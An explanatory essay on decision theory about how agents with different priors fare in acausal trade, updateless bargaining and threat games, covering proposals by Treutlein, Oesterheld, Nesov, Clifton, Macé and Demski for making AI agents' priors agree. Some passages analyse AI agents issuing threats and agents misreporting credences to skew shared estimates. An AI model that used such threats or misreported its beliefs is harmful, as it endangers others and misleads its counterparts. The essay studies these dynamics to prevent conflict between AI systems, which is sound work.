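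These results also assume that everyone knows the model, including the prior, and commits once to a compromise. An agent's utility is assumed to be the sum of separate contributions from each universe, which excludes, for example, agents who care about the average happiness of all beings everywhere.

### Square roots and logarithms

In the simplest example, there are two types of agent, which have equal resources and are equally likely under the common prior. Each agent chooses how to divide its resources between its own goals and the other type's. Without a deal, each agent spends everything on its own goals.

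Suppose first that utility is the square root of the resources spent on a goal. Let p be the probability that each agent gives to its own type, and let both types spend a share s on their own goals, with each agent's total resources set to 1. For a large number of universes, an agent's expected utility per universe is

p × √s + (1 − p) × √(1 − s)

If p is 1/2, the Nash solution is to split resources equally. Each agent then expects 0.71, compared with 0.5 without a deal, a gain of 41 percent. If p is 3/4, each agent spends 90 percent of its resources on its own goals and 10 percent on the other type's. Each then expects 0.79 instead of 0.75, a gain of only about 5 percent, which is another instance of Armstrong's double decrease.

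If utility is the logarithm of resources, trade holds up much better. With r units of resources, the best deal is to spend pr units on one's own goals and (1 − p)r on the other type's. The gain, as a percentage of what each agent expects without a deal, depends on r:

| Probability of own type | Square root | Logarithm, r = 100 | Logarithm, r = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 3/4 | 5% | 17% | 30% |
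| 9/10 | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

The difference comes from how much utility a small share of the resources produces. With square roots, a tenth of the resources produces 32 percent of the utility that all of them would. With logarithms and a billion units, it produces 89 percent. An agent that gives up a quarter of its resources loses 13 percent of its utility in its own universe with square roots, but only 1.4 percent with logarithms. An agent with logarithmic utility and vast resources can therefore keep giving generously even if it doubts that the other type is common. As resources grow without limit, the gain approaches (1 − p)/p, which is 100 percent at p = 1/2 and 33 percent at p = 3/4. The doubt then reduces the gain only once, because the other party is less likely to be there but gives nearly as much utility if it is.

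### Fixed priors instead of private information

The agents who put 3/4 on their own type disagree only because each has conditioned on different information. An updateless agent would keep weighting universes by the common prior, under which both types are equally likely, and the gain in the square-root case would return to 41 percent. Treutlein leaves open whether agents should condition on their own type. Becoming updateless after learning one's type would be too late, for the reason Armstrong gave.

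Now suppose the agents' priors themselves differ. Agent A's prior gives 3/4 to universes of A's type, and agent B's prior gives 3/4 to universes of B's type. The arithmetic doesn't change, so in the square-root case each agent should still give 10 percent of its resources, for an expected gain of about 5 percent. But becoming updateless no longer helps, because neither agent has an earlier and more even prior to go back to.

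Whether evidence helps depends on what the agents disagree about. If many universes of both types exist and the agents disagree about how many there are of each, both might study how minds evolve and find that the two types are equally common. Both would have this evidence when they carried out the trade, so their policies could include a more generous deal for that case, just as the optimist and the sceptic could agree to pay if the coin proved fair.

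Suppose instead that only one universe exists, and that a chance event early in its history determined whether agents of A's type or B's type would arise. When A comes into existence, it learns how the event turned out. If A updates, it knows that no agents of B's type exist, and it spends everything on its own goals. If A is updateless, it still gives 10 percent to the goals of agents that never existed, because it expects that they would have done the same for its goals. If both priors had been even, each agent would have given half. No discovery could move A and B from giving 10 percent to giving half, because every observation either of them makes comes from a branch in which the other is absent.

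The lack of a common prior also makes the terms harder to work out. In Treutlein's model, an agent that knows the prior can calculate what any other type believes and what deal it will therefore expect. A and B cannot ask each other's priors, so they would have to guess them. Suppose A assigns probability 3/4 to its own type and assumes that B does the same for B's type. A then gives 10 percent, and would not regard this as cheating. B thinks both types are equally likely, assumes A agrees, and gives half. By its own prior, B expected 0.71 but gets 0.51, barely more than the 0.5 it would have had without trade.

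When types are not equally likely, Treutlein adjusts the Nash solution by raising each type's gain to the power of its prior probability before multiplying, so that more common types have more weight. Agents with different priors have no agreed probability to use as the exponent. Treutlein warns that dropping the common prior could reduce the gains further or break the analysis completely, and suggests that future work might give each agent its own distribution over types.

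### When disagreement creates trade

Disagreement reduces the gains from trade in the example where A and B each expect their own type to be more common, because each spends resources on the other's goals mainly in universes it considers likely and benefits in universes it considers unlikely. If each instead gives its own type a probability of only 1/4, disagreement increases the gains. Without a deal, each then has an expected utility of 0.25 in the square-root case. The best equal exchange is for each to spend 90 percent of its resources on the other's goals, which raises the expected utility of both to 0.79, a gain of 0.54. By comparison, agents with even priors gain 0.21 from trade, and those who favour their own type gain 0.04.

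Disagreement can also determine whether agents trade at all, as it did for the paperclip and staples maximisers. If utility is proportional to resources, agents who assign their own type a probability of only 1/4 would accept an exchange that wastes more than half of what they hand over, because each expects to receive three times as often as it gives.

The disagreement matters here, not the fact that one type is more common. Treutlein works out a case in which everyone agrees that three quarters of all agents are of the first type. In the square-root case, the Nash solution raises the first type's expected utility from 0.75 to 0.92 and the second type's from 0.25 to 0.39. Both types gain a lot, even though the second has little to offer, because they agree on how much each side's promises are worth.

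If priors express how much an agent cares about different worlds, as Dai suggests, none of this is puzzling. Agents have much to gain from trade when they care most about worlds that others control. They have little to gain when they care most about worlds where their own kind is in charge, because they already have most of what they want, like two people who each hold their favourite fruit.

### Weights chosen before anyone knows who gains

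Agents who cooperate by adding up everyone's utilities must decide how much weight each value system gets. Oesterheld argues that they should fix these weights before learning which agents the weights favour. In his example, two agents will each receive two buttons that control a distant cake machine, and each can press only one. The first button sends cake to the agent that presses it, and the second sends 20 percent more cake to the other agent. The machine makes either strawberry or vanilla cake, but the agents don't yet know which. One agent likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry.

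Suppose a unit of cake is worth 2 to the agent that prefers its flavour and 1 to the other. If the agents weight their utilities equally, the one that prefers the flavour gets all 2.2 units, worth 4.4, and the other gets nothing. If the machine makes vanilla, the first agent may want to renegotiate. It could propose doubling the weight on its own utility because vanilla is worth less to it. Each agent would then press the button that sends cake to the other, and each would get 1.2 units, worth 1.2 to the first agent and 2.4 to the second.

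Before they know the flavour, and with even odds, the agents value the three possibilities as follows:

- no cooperation: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5
- weights chosen after they learn the flavour: 0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.8
- equal weights fixed in advance: 0.5 × 4.4 = 2.2

Both therefore do best by committing to equal weights in advance, although one of them will end up with no cake. Oesterheld concludes that information that would change the weights can do harm, and that cooperators would do better to become updateless before they learn it. He doubts that this will matter much in practice, because few discoveries would tell an agent how a compromise across the whole universe affects its values.

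His calculation assumes that the agents agree about the machine. Suppose instead that each gives a probability of 3/4 to its less preferred flavour. Equal weights are then worth only 0.25 × 4.4 = 1.1 to each, less than the 1.25 that each expects without cooperation. Weights chosen later are worth 1.5. The agents could do better still by sending all the cake to whichever of them likes it less, because each would then get its cake in the branch it considers three times as likely as the other. Each values this policy at 0.75 × 2.2 = 1.65. Critch and Russell's moving weights lead to the same policy. Agents with different priors therefore have to take those priors into account as well as fix the weights early.

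### Many small contracts

A single compromise among all agents would require them to settle every difference of this kind at once. Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, prefers to think of hypothetical agents as negotiating many contracts of limited scope. Each contract influences only the agents that adopt it, and an agent's behavior results from all the contracts that apply to it. The parties to a contract can be versions of one agent that know different things, or separate agents with different priors or preferences.

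Nesov illustrates this with the hundredth digit of π. One agent knows that it is odd. A hypothetical second agent "knows" that it is even, which is impossible if the first is right, so the first has no direct reason to deal with it. But a third agent that hasn't calculated the digit takes both possibilities seriously. The first agent may have reason to coordinate with the third, and through it with the second. Nesov compares contracts between such agents to laws, social norms and moral principles, which govern only a narrow part of many people's behaviour. A contract can be much simpler than the agents that follow it, so the agents may be able to find the same contract without simulating each other in detail.

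Separate contracts let agents with different priors trade while agreeing only about the branches each contract covers. Two agents may have irreconcilable views about most of the universe and still exchange favours over a coin that both consider fair. This works only if the contracts don't affect each other. They do for an agent that believes in Demski's Lizard World, because a promise to pay in one mugging on Earth can make it lose the lizards' reward. Its disagreement with another agent about the lizards then becomes a disagreement about the coin contract too.

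Smaller deals also attract agents that would fare badly under a general compromise. Treutlein gives an example with three agents, each of which gets 3 without cooperation. The Nash solution gives the first two about 4.3 each and the third about 5.7, because the first two can do a lot for the third but it can do little for them. If the first two deal only with each other, they get 5 each, so they have reason to leave the third out.

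Contracts between pairs of agents can miss some opportunities. For example, the first of three agents may be able to help only the second, the second only the third, and the third only the first. No two of them have anything to exchange, but all three can gain from a joint arrangement. Each agent must assign enough probability to the others existing and cooperating, so a single agent with an unfavourable prior can prevent the deal.

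### A shared veil of ignorance

The agents could also reason as if they didn't yet know who they were. The philosopher John Rawls proposed choosing principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides people's future place in society from them. Agents behind such a veil wouldn't know their own goals or circumstances, so they might all choose the same joint policy and then carry out their parts of it.

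The agents would first have to agree on how much of their knowledge to ignore. A commenter on Soto's post suggested that they should ignore what they have observed about the world but use anything they have calculated, so that they would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Soto replied that philosophers have long doubted whether there is a sharp boundary between the two kinds of knowledge. Even if all superintelligences drew it in the same place, some might still expect to gain by not responding to certain calculations. Soto would give up that advantage if he were sure that everyone else would, but he thinks this is unlikely, partly because superintelligences may start with very different priors and make commitments before their opinions have had time to converge.

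An agent behind a veil that hides its identity still has a prior about who it might turn out to be. Suppose A and B each try to be impartial by weighting every set of goals by the probability of having those goals. Each assigns probability 3/4 to its own type, and utility is the square root of resources. A concludes that every agent in every universe should spend 90 percent of its resources on A's goals and 10 percent on B's, while B concludes the reverse. A therefore expects a utility of 0.95 but gets 0.79, because B gives A's goals a tenth of its resources instead of nine tenths. B falls short by the same amount, even though both agents followed the rule they would have chosen without knowing who they were.

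## Ways to bring different priors together

If different priors lead agents into conflicts or missed deals, an obvious remedy is to give them the same prior. Designers could do this before the agents exist, or the agents could change their priors later. The second is harder, because an updateless agent judges any such change by the prior it already has.

### Agreement among designers

*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* lists three ways for AI developers to avoid the misfiring threats in Clifton's model. They could build one agent together. They could build separate agents but coordinate fully on how the agents learn and act. Or they could agree only on procedures for the most dangerous encounters, including a way for the agents to reach a common credence.

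The last option asks the least of the developers. They choose a loss function, a formula that scores how badly a credence fits a set of data. When two of their agents meet and the stakes are high, both agents take the data they have observed in common and adopt the credence with the lowest loss:

p(H) = the value of p that minimises L(p, H)

where H is the shared data and L is the loss function. The agents can learn and reason differently in every other respect. In the numerical example used earlier, the target yields if its credence that the threatener has bound itself is above 0.1. If both agents use p(H), the threatener knows whether the target will yield, so it never has to carry out a threat.

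Suppose the agents have records of 40 similar encounters, and the threatener had bound itself in six of them. If L adds the squared errors, the best credence is 6/40, or 0.15, and the target yields. If L adds the absolute errors, the best credence is zero, because most threateners had not bound themselves, and the target refuses. Either formula prevents the disaster, but using squared errors favours threateners and using absolute errors favours targets. Developers would find it easier to agree on a formula before they knew which role their agents would play.

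Averaging the agents' reported credences would be simpler, but the target would still have a reason to understate its own. Suppose both would honestly report 0.15, and the target would have to yield at that average. The target can lower the average to 0.075 by reporting zero instead. The threatener has the opposite incentive, and if the target reports zero, it can raise the average to 0.5 by reporting 1.

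*Collaborative game specification* (Clifton 2021) suggests a way to discourage such lies when agents have to agree on a whole model of their situation. Each agent reports its model and refuses to continue if the other's report is too far from its own. If neither refuses, they average the two models and act on the result. In Clifton's example, two agents play Chicken with slightly different estimates of the payoffs. Without talks, each plays its part in the equilibrium it estimates has the highest total payoff, and they crash a quarter of the time. A shared model prevents these crashes, but an agent that accepted every report would invite large lies. So even honest agents must sometimes fail to agree, and this is most likely when their models really are far apart.

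Clifton also warns that the agents may settle on a model in which conflict is still an equilibrium. Training them to use the method might encourage them to maximise a utility function in other situations, where this could be dangerous. The developers also still face a version of the same problem, because they have to coordinate on how to train their agents.

Rohin Shah, who summarised Clifton's earlier proposal in the Alignment Newsletter, was the commenter who preferred to describe the problem as not knowing who one is dealing with. He also commented on Clifton's post that developers who could coordinate their agents' priors exactly might as well deploy a single agent. A reply gave reasons to want several, such as avoiding a single point of failure or a concentration of power. It also suggested that developers might be able to coordinate enough to settle on a prior but not to plan for every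 situation. This answers Shah's point, because one rule for forming credences can cover encounters that nobody has listed, though each agent still has to know that the other is following the rule.

For updateless agents, the developers also have to decide which data the rule may use. If H includes proof that the threatener has bound itself, p(H) rises to one and the target yields, though an updateless target may have wanted to avoid yielding. The developers could prevent this by applying the rule only to data from before the threat.

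The common prior that Nayebi's procedure finds is not enough either, because it only has to fit the agents' posteriors. Once the optimist and the sceptic have seen heads, the procedure could return a prior that gives tails a probability of 0.5 or one that gives it 0.05. An updateless agent in the mugging would pay if the probability were 0.5 and refuse if it were 0.05.

### Revising a prior for new possibilities

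Macé and colleagues propose open-minded updatelessness for priors that are bad because the agent failed to think of something. When the agent conceives of a new possibility, it replaces its prior with the one it now thinks it should have had when it became updateless. It then follows the policy that is best under the new prior, among those consistent with its past actions. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan.

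This differs from conditioning, which only redistributes probability among possibilities the agent already had in mind. The agent also doesn't condition its new prior on the observation that prompted the revision. In the earlier game of Chicken, suppose Alice at first thinks only of normal predictors, which give way to a driver who always dares, so she plans always to dare. Then she sees the predictor dare, and it occurs to her that some predictors may be crazy and dare whatever she does.

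If Alice decides that she should have given crazy predictors a probability of 1/2, her expected payoff is −5 for always daring and −1 for swerving, so she swerves. If she settles on 0.05, she dares and crashes, like the updateless Alice who had known about crazy predictors from the start.

Normal predictors can exploit such revisions. If a normal predictor foresees that Alice will settle on a probability above 1/10, it can dare on purpose. The dare makes her think of crazy predictors and swerve, so she loses 1. A closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing, because the same predictor would have swerved.

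Macé and colleagues also define an unexploitable version, in which the agent keeps its old policy whenever revising it would open it to exploitation. In this game, such an agent always dares, even though daring has an expected payoff of −5 under a revised prior of 1/2. They prefer the exploitable version, because a policy that is best under the revised prior is worth having even if some opponents take advantage of it. But the exploitable version gives opponents a reason to behave in strange new ways so that others will revise their priors, which could restart the race to commit that Kokotajlo described.

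An agent may therefore not want to stay open-minded. Macé and colleagues think it would choose to become closed-minded only if considering new possibilities takes too much computation, if it might later adopt beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or if others respond better to a fixed policy. For instance, a fixed policy may be easier to simulate and so make a more effective commitment. In the comments on Soto's post, Clifton argued that it would be arbitrary for an agent to expect harm from open-mindedness without a specific reason.

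Open-mindedness need not bring two agents' priors together. Reverse Bayesianism, a popular rule for revising beliefs when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, keeps the ratio between the probabilities of any two possibilities the agent already knew about. Suppose the optimist and the sceptic had never considered that the coin might land on its edge, and both now give this a probability of 0.1. The optimist then gives heads and tails 0.45 each, while the sceptic gives them 0.855 and 0.045. Their odds of heads to tails are still 1:1 and 19:1.

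Some philosophers reject this as a general rule, because becoming aware of a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. The odds might then change, but the definition of open-mindedness doesn't require the two agents' odds to move closer together. The agents may also disagree about how probable the new possibility is. And an agent that merely underestimated a possibility is already aware of it. The two updateless drivers who crashed had both considered unyielding opponents and given them a probability of 0.05, so nothing new would prompt them to revise their priors.

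Agents could also revise their priors by reflecting on the principles for choosing one, as Clifton mentions in a comment collected in *All of JesseClifton's Comments + Replies*. If there is an objectively correct prior, two agents might both find it this way. But Macé and colleagues are not sure that suitable principles exist, and existing ones can conflict. For example, treating all hypotheses as equally likely gives crazy predictors a probability of 1/2, whereas an agent that considers how evolution would have shaped its opponents might assign them a much lower probability.

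### Updating after a delay

The delayed updating that Demski considers in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* would change the agent's standard of evaluation even if it never thought of anything new. Let P₀ be the agent's prior and Pₜ its posterior after t weeks of observations. Under a condition that Demski calls Eventual Learning, the agent in week t follows the best policy by

P_f(t)

where f(t) may lag behind t but must grow without limit. If f(t) always equals t, the agent is an ordinary updating agent. If f(t) stayed at zero, which the condition rules out, it would be updateless.

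Suppose the optimist and the sceptic both use a lag of 50 weeks, and the predictor asks for payment every week over the same coin toss. The optimist pays each week for the first 50 weeks. From week 51, its lagged posterior includes the result of the toss, so it refuses, as the sceptic has all along. The rule also ends disputes about Lizard World once the agents' lagged posteriors make them certain that they are on Earth. The agents can still pay in muggings that use a new coin every week, because the latest toss is too recent to be included in their lagged posteriors.

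After the delay, the agents still have the disagreements that updating agents would have. If the evidence is ambiguous in the way Acemoglu and colleagues describe, the agents may disagree forever. They may also keep disagreeing about universes that neither can observe.

By the optimist's original prior, the rule halves the expected value, from $45,000 for paying for a hundred weeks to $22,500 for stopping after 50. An updateless optimist that expected such a mugging would therefore refuse to adopt the rule.

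More generally, agents that follow the rule give up deals in which a payment falls due after they have updated on the fact it depends on. If the optimist and the sceptic bet on a toss but arrange to pay after a year, neither will pay, so they lose gains they valued at $200 and $70. If one agent has a shorter lag than the other, the shorter lag limits how late a payment can fall due. A longer lag preserves more deals but leaves disputes open for longer.

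Demski considers a second condition, Learning-UDT, which requires that for every n there be a time after which all the agent's choices are best by Pₙ. This includes P₀, so the agent can meet the condition without abandoning its original prior and has no reason to resist. But no prior that gives serious weight to the endless mugging on a single toss can meet it, because paying for ever may be best by P₀ while refusing is best by P₁. The prior has to limit how far branches can affect each other, and Demski concedes that reality may contain no such limit. Whether a broad prior can meet the condition is an open problem.

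Demski argues for this kind of learning with a thought experiment. An AI's designers know exactly what humans value, but they have only narrowed the human prior down to two candidates. One candidate is so bad by the other's standards that even an AI that gave both equal weight would cause a catastrophe. The designers would want the AI to find out which prior is correct and then use it. Demski thinks agents in general are still working out which prior is correct, and so should be able to change theirs. Two such agents would come to share a prior only if they reached the same answer.

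Bargaining between branches could also bring agents closer together. In Demski's example, an agent with $500 receives five requests for $100, all based on one coin toss, with a prize of $10,000 for each payment. Nash bargaining maximises the product of the agent's final wealth in the two branches, so the agent should pay twice, which leaves it with $300 in one branch and $20,500 in the other.

This rule ignores the agents' prior odds, so the optimist and the sceptic would both pay twice. If they instead weighted the branches by those odds, raising each branch's wealth to the power of its prior probability, the optimist would still pay twice but the sceptic would never pay. The unweighted rule is partly arbitrary, because its result depends on how the agents divide up the possibilities. If they counted heads as three possibilities instead of one, they would pay only once.

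### Why an agent keeps its prior

In the same post, Demski described it as an unproven conjecture that an updateless agent would not want to change its decision rule. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves versions of this conjecture under certain assumptions. In the paper's terms, a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it over time.

Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. The theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour and not on the reasoning behind it. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another that produces the same behaviour without it. Under the second policy, the agent pretends to modify itself, then does whatever the modified version would have done. The two policies have the same value, so the agent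 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

The same reasoning applies to a change of prior, which in a fair world matters only through the behaviour it leads to. Let π_P be the best policy by the agent's present prior P, and π_Q the best by some other prior Q. By definition,

EU_P(π_P) ≥ EU_P(π_Q)

Measured by its current prior, each agent would lose by adopting the other's. The optimist would refuse to pay in the mugging and lose $450, while the sceptic would pay and lose $45. The agents are indifferent to the change when both priors lead to the same behaviour.

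The result needs stronger assumptions if the agent chooses each act separately, as in Dai's first version of the theory. As in the earlier example, such an agent can settle for $10 when it could have had $20, so it may want to modify itself to choose its acts together. The theorems for such agents therefore assume that they do not settle for worse outcomes in this way.

A problem can also be unfair because it rewards agents for having a particular prior. Suppose someone reads agents' source code and pays $1,000 to any agent whose prior for tails is one half. The sceptic would then adopt that prior, because the $1,000 exceeds the $45 it expects to lose in the mugging.

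These theorems don't require the agent's prior to be good. Demski and colleagues see this as a serious problem for agents that are uncertain about mathematics, whose early beliefs can be almost anything. They want such agents to act as if they had updated whenever that benefits the agents, and they use a variant of the mugging to show when it does. The predictor uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. It shows the agent several demonstration tosses, then makes a final toss, asking for $10 if the coin lands heads and possibly paying $100 if it lands tails.

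In one version, the reward depends on what the agent would have done on heads after the same demonstration. The best policy is to estimate the bias from the demonstration and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. In the other version, the reward depends on the total probability that the agent would pay, taken over all the demonstrations it might have seen. The best policy is to pay regardless of what the demonstration shows. So an updateless agent acts on the demonstration only if the predictor also takes it as given. As they watch more of the same tosses, two agents with different priors can come to agree in the first version, but they may still disagree in the second because their original odds for the final toss continue to matter.

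An agent can defer to another's prior without giving up its own. Demski's 2024 post notes that Alice can consider Bob's beliefs more accurate than hers if she doesn't yet know them in detail. Her prior then satisfies

P_A(X | P_B(X) = y) = y

so that on learning Bob's probability for X, she would adopt it. If the optimist's prior treats the sceptic's as a reliable guide to the coin in this way, its best policy is to pay only if the sceptic's probability for tails turns out to be above 1/11. It therefore refuses when it learns that the number is 0.05. But an optimist whose prior doesn't already trust the sceptic has no reason to defer.

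### When both agents gain

In a fair world, an updateless agent never gains by changing its prior unilaterally, but it might agree to change if the other agent does too. Often this would leave both worse off. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from their bet on the colour of the cake. If both adopted even odds, they would split the cake instead, which is worth only 20 to each. A and B each give a probability of 3/4 to their own type, and each expects 0.79 from acausal trade when utility is the square root of resources. If both adopted even priors, they would share their resources equally, and each would expect only 0.71 by its original prior. In both cases, the agents had already found terms that suited their different priors, so they would lose some of the gains by adopting the same one.

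Two agents can both benefit from adopting a shared prior if their different priors would otherwise lead to conflict. If two drivers in Chicken each assign a probability of 0.08 to unyielding opponents, both would gain 0.3 by moving to a shared prior under which they let a fair coin decide who swerves. Each has to make its change conditional on the other's, because a driver that stops daring on its own may lose to one that keeps daring. They could instead keep their priors and agree to use the coin, but a shared prior might also settle other conflicts they had not foreseen.

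Developers can gain in the same way from a procedure for sharing credences. Suppose a successful threat transfers 1 unit from the target to the threatener, and both lose 10 units if the threatener carries out its threat. Two developers each think their agent is equally likely to play either role, and that the threatener will carry out its threat in one encounter in fifty. Gains and losses from successful threats cancel out on average, so each developer expects to lose 0.2 units per encounter. A shared credence would prevent this loss for both of them, even if they disagreed about everything else.

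An agent that already knows it is the threatener may see things differently. If it is 95 percent sure that the target will yield, it values making the threat at

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45

The threatener would then reject any procedure it expected to produce a credence below 0.1, because the target would refuse and the threat would be pointless. Clifton suggests that a threatener might prefer to coordinate if it thought it was likely enough to have misjudged the target, but leaves open how agents should decide when to use such a procedure.
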